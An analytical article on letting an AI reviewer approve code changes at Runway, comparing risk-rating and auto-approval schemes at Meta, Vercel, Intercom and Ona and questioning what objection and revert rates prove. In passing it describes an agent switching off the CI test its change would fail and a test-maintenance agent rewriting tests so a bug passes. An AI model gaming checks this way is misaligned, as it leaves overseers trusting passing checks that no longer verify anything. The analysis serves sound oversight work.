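Runway's remaining queue would clear if the AI reviewer could approve changes as well as comment on them. Alvarez acknowledges that this meant merging code no person had read. Runway therefore wanted evidence that the AI's approvals matched its engineers' judgment, and limited which changes an AI could approve alone.

### Runway's approval rules

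An agent rates each pull request as low, medium or high risk, and picks the higher rating when it is unsure. A low-risk change can merge with only an AI's approval, and so can a medium-risk change if the repository's ceiling allows it. The ceiling is the highest rating at which an AI may approve alone. It is medium by default and can be lower for particular files or folders. A high-risk change goes through a deeper verification pass and then to a person.

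Some changes need a code owner's approval whatever their rating. These are database migrations (changes to how a database is organised) and changes to CI and deployment configuration, secrets such as passwords and access keys, and authentication code, which checks who a user is.

One of four invented examples is the new upload error message from earlier, with its updated test. The risk agent would probably rate this change low risk, so it could merge once the AI reviewer approved it.

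Another change makes the app retry a failed upload three times. It affects every customer who uploads a file, but engineers could easily undo it, so the agent might rate it medium. In a repository with the default ceiling, AI approval would be enough. If the code sat in a folder with a low ceiling, perhaps because the folder also held billing code, a person would have to approve it.

A third change replaces the service that stores customers' videos. A mistake could destroy files that reverting the code would not restore. The agent should rate this change high, which sends it to a person after the verification pass.

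In the last change, an engineer asks for a more helpful login error. The page currently answers every failed attempt with "Incorrect email or password", and the new version would say "No account with this email" when that is the problem. Strangers could then try one address after another to find out who has an account. The agent could easily rate the change low risk because it alters only a few words. But a code owner must approve it because it touches authentication, and that person is likely to know why the old message was vague.

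This safeguard works only if the system recognises the change as authentication. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a similar approval scheme at the web hosting company, which identifies protected code by its path. If Runway did the same, and the login message sat in one shared file with all the app's other text, the path would not identify the change as authentication, and the risk rating would be the only protection. Rounding the rating up would help only if the agent noticed that it was unsure.

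Reviewing even a change of wording can require wide knowledge of the codebase. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes how the customer service company tested its AI approver on old pull requests. The AI objected to a one-line text change, and engineers assumed the objection was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere.

CI configuration needs an owner because the other safeguards rely on CI. An agent could change the product and, in the same pull request, switch off the test that would have failed. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a passing check gives no independent assurance if the change also altered that check. Among outside contributors in that study, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower when the author was an agent.

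### What 15 objections in 977 approvals can show

In Runway's trial, the AI reviewer approved changes alongside people until mid-October. After that, its approval alone was enough to merge a change. In September and October, people objected to 15 of the 977 pull requests that the AI approved, or about 1.5%. If those 977 are typical of the changes it approves, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 2.5%. Alvarez reports that the rate was about the same before and after the switch.

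The 1.5% objection rate is good evidence that the AI was not regularly approving changes that engineers could see were unacceptable. It is weaker evidence about how many bad changes the AI approved, because a person can object only after reading a change and noticing the problem. The objection rate is roughly the share of approved changes that are bad, times the chance that somebody reads a bad change properly, times the chance that the reader notices the problem. If people read half the changes properly and noticed half the bad ones among them, about 6% of the approved changes would be bad, or about 60 of the 977. If they read every change properly and noticed nine in ten of the bad ones, the share would be about 1.7%.

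A person can approve a change with little reading. Before Vercel automated any approvals, people approved over half of the pull requests in its largest repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. After Vercel stopped requiring human approval for low-risk changes, people still chose to review 43% of them. If Runway's engineers behaved similarly after mid-October, more than half of the changes that merged on AI approval got no human review.

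Fifteen objections are too few to show that the rate held steady after the switch. If, for example, eight came before it and seven after, from equal numbers of approvals, the true rate could have more than doubled or fallen by two-thirds. A steady rate might be reassuring, because fewer readers should raise fewer objections unless they chose to read the most doubtful changes.

People may also read less closely once an AI has approved a change. No experiment at Runway tested this, but open-source projects provide some related evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in their early reviews to 36.8% in their late ones, and comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects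 fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so the drop in comments does not prove that reviewers read less.

Independent reviewers can be far stricter than Runway's were. In METR's blind test, maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written pull requests that their projects had previously merged. Those were old changes in other codebases, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Runway's engineers objected only to serious problems or often did not review changes afresh.

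The 1.5% also leaves out good changes that the AI refused to approve. Suppose it approved 1,000 changes and refused 500, and engineers would have accepted 400 of those 500. Its objection rate would be the same, but people would still have 500 changes to review. An AI that approved only spelling corrections could have a rate below 1.5%. Runway's reviewer evidently approves more than that, since about seven in ten of the merges it reviews in the core API repository now go through on its approval alone.

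That also means the AI may now be approving a wider range of changes than it did in the trial. The 977 approvals are few compared with the roughly 8,200 pull requests Runway merged in October alone. If they came mostly from one repository or from the simplest changes, the 1.5% figure may not hold for the rest.

### A harder test for an AI approver

Blind double review would deal with several of these problems. Runway could pick 300 pull requests at random, including some that the AI refused, and have two engineers judge each one without seeing the AI's verdict or each other's. The rate at which the engineers disagree with each other is a benchmark for the AI. If they disagree on 12% of changes, and each disagrees with the AI on about 13%, then the AI agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. Runway would also learn how many good changes the AI refuses. This would take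 600 careful reviews, or 24 working days for the team in the earlier example that can review 25 changes a day.

Two engineers and an AI can still all miss the same fault. To measure misses, engineers could plant known faults in ordinary changes, put these changes in the normal queue and block them from merging. The changes should go through the risk agent as well as the AI reviewer. Suppose engineers plant 100 faults, the risk agent sends 40 to people, and the AI reviewer catches 45 of the other 60. The remaining 15 would have merged without anyone reading them. A small test would prove little, because even if the AI caught all 30 planted faults, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

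The benchmark by Yang and colleagues is close to this design but uses real past bugs instead of planted ones. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A good set of planted faults would therefore include changes with confident but wrong descriptions. Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports merging changes without a person reading them only when the changes are narrow and a mistake would do little harm.

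### How well can anyone predict a risky change?

Runway's rules depend on the risk agent finding those narrow, harmless changes. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), the main danger of such schemes is that a high-risk change gets a low rating and skips the stricter review.

The best-documented rating system is Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a code change is to cause a severe fault that affects users. Meta used to stop nearly all changes at busy times such as Black Friday, and it built the score to stop only the riskiest. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024) compares several ways to calculate the score. One is logistic regression, a simple statistical model, using about a dozen signals such as the number of files changed, the author's experience with them and whether they had caused earlier incidents. The others are language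 models that read the code change, its title and its test plan.

The table shows the share of fault-causing changes each method would have stopped, depending on how many changes Meta was willing to hold back. The last two columns show results for the same language model before and after Meta fine-tuned it (trained it further) on past changes, some of which had caused severe faults.

| Riskiest changes held back | Chosen at random | Logistic regression | Language model, not fine-tuned | Language model, fine-tuned |
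|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 12% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 23% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 76% | 89% |

The language model did worse than the simple regression until it was trained on Meta's own incidents. According to Meta (2025), the score had helped the company end its major code freezes by 2025.

A risk rating can look accurate but be useless, because severe faults are so rare. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an outage. A system that rated every change as low risk would be right 99.8% of the time but prevent no outages. Among 10,000 changes, about 20 would cause an outage. Based on the 2024 results, holding back the riskiest 1,000 would stop eight or nine of those 20, along with more than 990 harmless changes. Holding back the riskiest half would stop about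 18, leaving two among the 5,000 changes that could skip human review.

Meta now uses the score in this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has landed more than 331,000 changes. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5% to qualify. An AI-written change must generally be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it belongs to an approved type of task with a clean record. An AI reviewer must also place every part of the change in a known safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

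Changes that went through this system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that difference comes from selecting safer changes. According to the 2024 results, the safest half of changes would cause about an eighth as many severe faults as the riskier half even if nobody reviewed either. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to the system at random, so the comparison cannot show how much the AI reviewer contributed.

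Companies without Meta's long incident history can rate the code change alone. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. They trained a standard machine-learning model on 28 features of each change, such as how deeply the code nests its conditions and how many style rules it breaks. The model found 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. On public data from the Apache open-source projects, it found 88% of the risky changes, but only 69% of its flags were right.

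Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the Prime Video changes, working from a prompt with the diff, the extracted features and a few examples. It found 78% of the risky changes, but only 16% of its flags were right. By rough count, the trained model flagged 127 changes to find 117 risky ones, while Claude flagged 740 to find 116. The two would have been about equally safe for deciding which changes may skip human review, since each missed roughly a fifth of the risky ones, but Claude would have sent people nearly six times as many changes to read. Newer models may be more precise.

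Vercel also uses a prompted model, from Google's Gemini family. It reads the diff, title and description, and quotes lines from the diff as evidence before rating the change's risk as low or high. It rates 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. About one security change in 12 therefore gets a low rating. Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and a person must always review changes to protected paths.

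Other companies rely mainly on fixed rules. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes the policy at Ona, which sells automated code review. An AI can approve a change only if the change has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch five sensitive areas, including database migrations, authentication and CI configuration. A person still clicks "merge". Such rules are easy to check, but they treat a 900-line rewrite of the payment code like a 900-line update to the help pages. Ona wrote its rules after two weeks of noting which changes people approved without adding anything, so the rules may miss whatever those people overlooked.

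The evidence on size limits is mixed. At Prime Video, measures of code complexity predicted incidents much better than the number of lines or files changed. But AI reviewers miss more bugs in large changes, and Yang and colleagues found that they also miss more in changes that mix product code with tests and configuration. A large, simple change may be unlikely to cause an incident but still be a poor candidate for AI approval, because the AI is more likely to miss any bug it contains. A rating system should account for both risks.

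Even a correct high-risk rating helps only if the person who gets the change does something useful with it. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Assigning an extra, well-chosen reviewer, and asking the change's author for a reason if they went ahead without that person's approval, led to more comments and more revisions. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. But the threshold is on Meta's own risk score, so the trial does not show that the extra reviewers prevented outages.

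Meta has also tried highlighting the parts of a change that its risk model weighted most heavily. Liu and colleagues found that the top two highlighted blocks covered the lines that had caused an outage about 54% of the time, so a reviewer who read only those blocks would not have seen those lines in nearly half the cases.

During Vercel's trial, one change to how its site redirected visitors caused an incident and had to be rolled back. The classifier had rated the change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

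## Who tests the product, repairs breaks and runs the line after approval?

Three stations remain on Runway's line after approval: QA, fixing breaks and running the line. According to Alvarez, people did all three at the start of 2026. Agents at other companies now do much of this work. Those companies' systems show how it can be automated, though Runway's may work differently.

### How an agent tests the running product

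A reviewer who tests a change by hand has to download it, start the application and click through whatever changed. *Let your AI agent capture its changes with the Playwright CLI* (Deschryver, 2026) describes a team that gave this job to its coding agent, which controls a browser from the command line.

For the upload error, the agent would run the app with the change in place, start recording video and open the upload page. The browser tool gives it a text outline of the page that labels each button and text box with a short code such as "e8". The agent uses these labels to choose what to click. It selects a file that is too large, gets a new outline and checks that the message states the right limit. Then it takes a screenshot, inspects it and attaches it to the pull request with the video. If the agent repeats the steps at phone width, the screenshot can show the message running off the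 screen. The outline probably would not show this, because it lists the words and not how they look. The video can show faults that a screenshot misses, such as a box that flashes empty before the text appears.

OpenAI hit the same bottleneck on the product it built from an empty repository. According to @IT's *5カ月でコード100万行を生成してソフトウェア構築 AIコーディングを生かすための工夫とは*, the team could not test by hand as fast as its agents wrote code. It therefore let the agents start a separate copy of the app for each change, with its own logs and performance measurements. Engineers could then set targets for an agent to check itself, such as a start-up time under 800 milliseconds.

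Separate copies also prevent a new queue. If every change has to use one shared test environment for 20 minutes, only 72 changes can get through in 24 hours, however many agents are waiting.

### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

Suppose the app limits each upload to 2 GB in total, but the coding agent mistakes this for a limit on each file. It writes the message "Each file must be under 2 GB" and a test that uploads a 3 GB file and checks for that message. The test passes and the agent's screenshots would look right, but a customer who selects three 1 GB files will see an instruction they have already followed. More tests from the same agent are unlikely to help, because it would base the expected results on the same mistake.

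A useful tester needs a source other than the new code for what the product should do. AI in Testing Daily's *Runtime Harness Governance in QA* (2026) describes CodeRabbit Verify, a service that entered public beta in November. It runs the changed app in an isolated environment and takes its test scenarios from the project's documentation and existing tests as well as the new code. If the help page gives the limit as "2 GB per upload", a tester working from that page has a reason to try several files at once. This fails if the page is out of date, or if the coding agent changed it to match the new code in the same pull request. The service also distinguishes an app that would not start from a fault in the change, so a test that never ran does not count as a pass.

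Other agents look for bugs that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's *Momentic builds software tests that adapt as products change*, a customer story, describes one called Mo. An engineer gives Mo the app's address, some test accounts and a description of how the app should work. Mo plans its own test cases, runs them in parallel and reproduces each bug before reporting it. On a benchmark of four open-source apps, Mo found 4.6 times as many known bugs as the best setup of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Momentic built that benchmark itself, and the ratio doesn't show what share of the known bugs Mo found.

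Momentic's agents also maintain existing tests. When a test fails, one agent judges whether the cause is a product bug, an intended change to the product, an outage at another company, an unstable dependency or an outdated test. If it decides the change was intended, another agent updates the test to match. A wrong decision could hide a bug for a long time. For example, if the upload message disappears by accident and the agent mistakes this for a redesign, the updated test will expect no message and will pass from then on.

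### From an alert to a repair

Some faults appear only after release. Spier, who heads ChatGPT's performance team, explains in the talk *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates* that some slowdowns appear only under a particular mix of real users' activity. OpenAI's Performance Factory therefore starts from automatic alerts on the live product.

OpenAI built this system gradually. Its engineers first investigated slowdowns by hand, then began asking Codex, the company's coding agent, for help, and later wrote their method down as instructions that Codex could reuse. By then, an engineer's part in an investigation was often just to copy an alert into Codex and paste the findings into Slack, much as Runway's engineers had carried CI failures back to an agent. OpenAI then automated the copying and pasting too.

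Now an alert opens a task. An agent works out when the slowdown began, which requests it affects and whether a deployment or settings change could explain it. The agent records its findings in the task and proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews. After the fix is live, another agent picks up the same task and checks whether performance is back to normal.

That last check needs a fair comparison. Suppose responses slow from 400 to 600 milliseconds at noon and a fix goes out at 10 p.m. If responses are back to 400 milliseconds at midnight, that may only be because fewer people are online. Comparing servers with and without the fix at the same moment would show whether it helped.

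In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600. *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) reports that around 400 cases reached a proposed fix. About 50 of the fixes OpenAI shipped matched or drew on the agents' suggestions, and about 15 were pull requests shipped exactly as Codex wrote them. OpenAI checked 100 of the suggested causes by hand and judged 70 accurate.

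The agents were therefore much better at diagnosis than at repair. The 15 unaltered fixes were about 4% of the cases with a proposed fix. The true success rate may be higher, since some proposals may still have been waiting for an engineer and some slowdowns may have ended without one. But OpenAI acknowledges that correct fixes have been harder to get than correct diagnoses. Some proposals were needlessly complicated, and others introduced new problems.

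Spier is also cautious about letting agents deploy fixes without supervision, because a mistake would reach users. A company would first need thorough tests, detailed monitoring and a way to release changes gradually. Until then, an agent can prepare a fix as an experiment and leave the launch to a person.

Alerts can miss slowdowns that build up from many small changes. If each of 300 changes makes a page 0.1% slower, the page ends up about 35% slower, although no single release looks bad. By the time users notice, undoing one change won't fix it. Spier suggests catching this drift early by having agents watch finer measures, such as the number of network requests in a standard test.

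### Revert or fix forward?

When a single change causes a fault, reverting it is usually the quickest repair. Engineers need to identify the change, but they can revert it without understanding why it caused the fault. Fixing forward requires a diagnosis and new code, which may itself be wrong, and customers still have the fault in the meantime.

Reverting gets harder once other changes depend on the faulty one. Suppose a function returns each account's upload limit in bytes. On Monday, a change makes it return megabytes, but the author forgets that the video editor's import page also uses it. For an account with a limit of 2,000 MB, the import page now receives 2,000, reads it as bytes and rejects almost every file.

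Nobody notices until Wednesday, and by then two more changes rely on the new unit. One displays the limit on the billing page, and the other checks file sizes in a new bulk uploader. If engineers revert only Monday's change, the import page works again, but the billing page shows customers a limit of 2,000,000,000 MB and the bulk uploader accepts files of practically any size. The revert might not produce a merge conflict, because the three changes could have edited different files. The engineers could revert all three, newest first, but they would lose two working features. Fixing forward is easier here, since one added line can convert the number for the import page.

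The faster a company merges changes, the sooner this problem arises. Runway's seven repositories averaged roughly 50 merges each per working day in October. Suppose each later change has a 2% chance of depending on a given faulty one. If somebody finds the fault after an hour, about six other changes have merged, and there is an 11% chance that at least one depends on it. After two working days, 100 have merged and the chance is 87%. Quick testing and alerts therefore help keep the simple repair available, as does pausing merges while main is broken.

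A team can also back out of a change with a feature flag, a switch in the code that turns a new behaviour on or off without a new release. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers used flags during a two-week effort in August to speed up the company's apps. Claude wrote the fixes and watched each deployment, while people approved every change. The team put risky changes behind flags and released the riskiest to employees first. It merged more than 3,000 changes and reported no rollbacks and no incidents that affected customers.

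Flags also make QA harder, because a fault may appear in only one combination of settings. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone will test. The engineers added nearly 200 flags and had removed more than half by the end of the two weeks.

Once a repair works, an automatic check can stop the fault from returning. After Claude sped up one heavily used piece of code, the team added a CI check that failed any change that made the code execute more processor instructions. The check counts instructions because running times vary too much between runs to be a reliable test.

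If engineers repair a break with a revert, the repair is easy to count in their records. A fix forward can look like any other change, so the revert rate can be low even when breaks are frequent.

### Running the line

Somebody still has to decide what enters the line, pass work between stages and notice when it gets stuck. The security company Abnormal has a system that automates much of this. Its *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* traces how the system handled a bug that kept leaving a customer's dashboard empty when they searched it.

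| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | A support engineer reported the bug |
| 09:02 | Agents had researched it and posted three possible fixes |
| 12:29 | An agent attached a plan and opened a draft pull request |
| 12:38 | The on-call engineer marked the finished change as ready |
| 12:40 | The on-call engineer approved it |
| 13:34 | A second engineer approved it, and it merged a minute later |
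| 16:06 | The on-call engineer closed the ticket after the regular deployment |

The whole process took more than seven hours, including 14 minutes of research and less than eight minutes of coding. A coding agent twice as fast would have saved about four minutes. The longest gaps were the three and a half hours before the plan appeared and the two and a half hours between the merge and the closing of the ticket.

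Abnormal chose this ticket as an illustration, so it may have gone unusually well. The system has researched more than 18,000 tickets and, since late April, merged more than 360 pull requests. The ratio of the two, about 2%, is not a success rate, because only some teams have opted into automated pull requests and many tickets may need no new code.

Shrivu recommends measuring how long each stage takes and how much feedback people give there, as well as the off-ramps. Stage times would show gaps like those in the table, which a single average for the whole line would hide.

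At Abnormal, any stage can hand work back to a person. The company treats this as a sign that the agents lacked context or tools, or that the software's design got in their way. Nearly 40 employees have written 88 short files for the agents that record where important code is, which product decisions are settled and whom to ask. Merged edits to these files reach the next run within 15 minutes. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a similar practice. When an agent failed, telling it to try harder almost never helped, so engineers asked which capability was missing and how to provide it.

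Shrivu would have people step in only to review at certain stages or to stop work that has gone wrong, and would feed every review back into the system. In the upload example, the engineer who repaired the import page could add a note that the limit is now in megabytes. A test that fails whenever a page reads the limit as bytes would be better, since an agent may overlook a note.

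## Do the figures show that delivery got faster and quality held?

Alvarez reports that, across the whole delivery line, the median wait for a first approval fell from more than two hours in September to roughly five minutes by mid-November, and weekly merges more than doubled. Alvarez also reports that engineers reverted agent-approved changes no more often than human-approved ones. Runway had no control group, such as a team that kept the old process, so new hires, newer models or the end of the summer holidays could also have affected these results.

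### Waiting for approval

The lack of a control group matters least for waiting times. When an AI can approve a change, nobody has to find a colleague with time to read it, so the wait should fall whatever else is happening at the company. Ona had almost the same result, with its median wait for a first approval falling from 2 hours 49 minutes to under five minutes. Stark reports that it dropped all at once, when the AI began approving changes. Hiring or better models would probably have shortened the wait more gradually.

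However, Runway's median wait no longer reflects the changes that wait for a person. In the core API repository, about seven in ten of the merges that the AI reviews need only its approval. Once AI approvals make up more than half of all approvals, the median wait is roughly the time an AI takes to approve a change. The table gives the waits, in minutes, for ten invented changes before and after AI takes over most approvals.

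| | Seven changes an AI may approve | Three changes that need a person | Median of all ten | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 20, 40, 60, 90, 120, 140, 180 | 240, 360, 600 | 130 | 185 |
| November | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 8 | 480, 720, 1,200 | 5 | 243 |

Here, the changes that need a person wait twice as long in November as in September, and the average wait rises by almost an hour. The median wait still falls from 130 minutes to five.

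At Runway, the wait for a person may have become shorter instead. If merges exactly doubled and seven in ten needed only AI approval in every repository, people would have had 60 changes to approve in November for every 100 they approved in September. Vercel reports a similar improvement. Its reviewers went from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to nine. But the 60 changes left for Runway's engineers would include the hardest ones to read, so the wait for review may not have fallen as much there.

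The speedup looks smaller in averages and long waits than in medians. At Vercel, changes that skipped human review took a median of half an hour to merge, but the average for all changes was still 10.9 hours, down from 29. At Ona, 27% of changes still waited more than ten minutes for approval. After a first approval, a change may still need a code owner's approval or another CI run before it reaches customers. Even so, most of the changes that Runway's AI reviews in its main repository no longer have to wait for a colleague, which is a real gain in speed.

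### Where the extra merges came from

Runway's total merges grew from about 8,200 in October to a pace of about 10,700 in November, according to the earlier estimate from its agent counts and shares. This estimate assumes the counts and shares cover the same repositories.

Merges that Runway attributed to its cloud agents grew by only about 70 between the two months, while all other merges grew by about 2,400, from roughly 5,100 to 7,500. The other merges therefore made up about 97% of the growth. Rounding in the published shares could change the total growth by a few hundred merges, but the agents' share would still be very small.

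Measuring growth from September gives a different result. If November's pace was more than double September's, Runway merged fewer than about 5,300 changes in September, including 592 from cloud agents. The agents could then account for most of the growth up to October, but no more than about half of the growth over the whole period.

Runway may count the work of agents on engineers' own machines as human work. Shorter waits may also have helped engineers get more done. At Vercel, pull requests per active author rose from 2.6 to 3.8 a week after the company stopped requiring human approval for low-risk changes.

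Engineers may also have divided the same work into more pieces. If small, safe changes skip the queue, an engineer has a good reason to split one large pull request into three small ones. Intercom's AI approver rejects large changes to encourage engineers to split them, because small changes are easier to test and undo. Splitting changes may be good practice, but it raises the number of merges without increasing the amount of work done.

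Before-and-after figures can overstate AI's effect on output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. When the researchers compared developers who had started using AI with those who had not in the same months, their main estimate of the increase due to AI was 1.46-fold, which accounts for less than half of the extra output.

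He and colleagues also looked for jumps in output after new AI models came out. As a check, they tested an invented release date in August 2025, when there was no launch, and found as large an effect as for the real releases. Output was rising so steadily that almost any date would have appeared to mark an improvement. Runway's merges were also growing quickly that autumn, so they would probably have been higher in November than in September even if one of the handovers had no effect.

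### What a merge counts

More merges do not necessarily mean a better product. *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) describes a team of two engineers whose pull requests rose 24-fold over six months as agents took over most of the coding. New features fell from 66% of pull requests to 16%, so feature pull requests rose only about sixfold. Guardrails, such as tests that stop bad changes, rose from 12% of pull requests to 36%.

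Even the sixfold figure is hard to interpret, because Cate's team had also started building fewer, bigger features. To see what the team has delivered, Cate looks at the headline features in its monthly board report, such as a referral programme and a browser extension. Runway could similarly list what its customers received in September and in November.

Mistakes can raise the count too. If an agent merges a faulty change and needs two more to repair it, Runway records three merges for one working feature, so the agent would look more productive than one that got it right the first time.

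A merge is also weak evidence of quality when nearly every change gets merged. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied 297 developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, when a US government order suspended it. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Access to the stronger model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

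Hua concludes that the higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. But the merge rate may have had little room to improve, because these developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week before Fable 5 came out. In a wider sample from the same study, authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. A better model could have produced clearer or more reliable code without changing the merge rate.

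Runway's merges had to meet a higher standard than that, but the standard changed partway through the comparison. In September, a person had to approve each change, but by November an AI's approval was enough for many of them. Some of the extra merges may be changes that a person would have sent back, and the totals would still count them as output.

### Who gets the safer changes

Runway reverted only about one in a thousand of the changes that merged on AI approval alone in October and November. Alvarez states that agent-approved changes did no worse than human-approved ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Runway's rules send the riskiest changes to people, so the AI could be a worse reviewer and still have the lower revert rate.

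Suppose people approve 6,000 low-risk changes and 4,000 high-risk ones. Engineers later revert 6 of the low-risk changes (0.1%) and 40 of the high-risk ones (1%), so the overall revert rate for people's approvals is 0.46%. The AI approves 10,000 low-risk changes, and engineers revert 20 of them (0.2%). The AI's revert rate is less than half the people's overall rate but twice their rate on low-risk changes.

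Vercel's results show how much the type of change can affect the revert rate. Before its trial, the company reverted 1.7% of all changes in the repository. During the trial, it reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people still reviewed in the usual way. That rate, 0.39%, is less than a quarter of the earlier one.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review, and two of the low-risk changes that people reviewed. This is encouraging, and comparing only low-risk changes is fairer than comparing all AI approvals with all human approvals. But the difference could easily be chance, and the true revert rate for the unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they were least sure about.

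Intercom reports a much larger gap, in this case between AI-written and human-written backend changes. It reverted 0.53% of the AI-written changes and 5.39% of the human-written ones, and takes this as a sign that its AI approver is at least as strict as its engineers. The tenfold difference could also arise if people write most of the large or difficult changes, particularly since the AI approver turns large ones away.

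Microsoft is more careful with similar figures from ten months of using a coding agent on .NET, its platform for building software. It describes pull requests from the agent and from people as "fundamentally different populations", because people choose complex work that needs judgment and give the agent more limited tasks. The tasks Microsoft gave the agent also changed during those months, so a rise in the agent's success rate would not necessarily mean the agent had improved.

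Runway's revert rate may also be based on very few reverts. If the company had merged 3,000 changes on AI approval alone and reverted three, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.02% to 0.3%. That would rule out frequent reverts but could not show whether the AI was somewhat better or worse than people on similar changes.

### Faults that never become reverts

AI-only merging began in mid-October, so when Alvarez published the figures, the oldest of these changes had been in main for about five weeks and the newest for only days. Some repairs may therefore not have been made yet. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied merged changes in popular open-source projects, and half of the repairs they found within 30 days of merging came in the first week.

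If reverts at Runway follow the same timing, and the company merged these changes evenly over the five weeks, about two-thirds of the reverts due within 30 days would already have happened. Counting the rest would raise the rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. This correction is small, but it leaves out faults that take months to appear. The correction would matter more if the human-approved changes in the comparison were older, because engineers would have had longer to find their faults.

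Faults that engineers fix with a later change, instead of reverting the original, are probably a bigger omission. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked at later bug fixes that touched the same files as a merged change, and had people and an AI judge decide which ones repaired that change. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' changes needed such a repair. Within the same projects and over the same period, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's.

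At that rate, 1,000 changes would need 45 repairs, while Runway would record only one revert. Runway's agents are much newer than those in the study, which worked between December 2024 and July 2025, so its repair rate may be far lower. Still, repairs could easily outnumber reverts there. In the study, agents also made about 70% of the repairs to their own changes, so at a company like Runway, agents could introduce and fix many faults with little attention from engineers.

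In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months. Developers changed or removed lines written by agents at about the same overall rate as lines written by people, but they made corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. Code quality can therefore differ even when the overall rates of change are similar.

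Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review, about 6% more for each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed merges. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may have other bad practices, but it is still a reason to follow Runway's changes for longer than a few weeks.

Security weaknesses can sit unnoticed in working code for years before anyone exploits them, and agents' changes in the same study introduced more of them than people's did. Ordinary faults may also be harder to trace when no person has read the change. An engineer who approved a new upload limit last week may remember it when customers complain about failed imports. If only an AI approved the change, engineers may patch the import page without linking the fault to the new limit.

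Revert rates can also overstate harm. Adams and colleagues report that changes that went through Meta's automated review had one-third the revert rate of other changes but one-fiftieth the incident rate. They note that engineers revert some changes as a precaution and fix some faults that never count as incidents.

A study by He and colleagues makes Runway's result more plausible. At the company they studied, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, yet reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, while pull requests rose by 1.8 times. The number of faults can therefore grow even when the revert rate is steady or falling. If Runway merges twice as many changes and reverts the same share of them, its engineers have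 twice as many breaks to deal with each week.

A measure of total harm would avoid this problem. For example, Intercom reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. Intercom has no control group either, but downtime is closer to what customers experience than a revert rate is.

### Figures that would answer the doubts

Runway disclosed several limits of its data, such as the agent merges it could not count. It also published both the number of agent merges and their share of the total, so readers can work out that most of the latest growth came from merges outside that count. Runway chose its tests in advance, but Vercel went further by publishing the conditions that would have ended its trial, including a revert rate above three times the usual 1.7%.

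Runway could report waiting times separately for changes that need a person, giving both the median and the wait that one in ten of them exceeds. It could also report merges per engineer, divided into features, repairs and maintenance, along with the typical size of a change. He et al. used size to check whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines while the number of pull requests rose, which is evidence against splitting.

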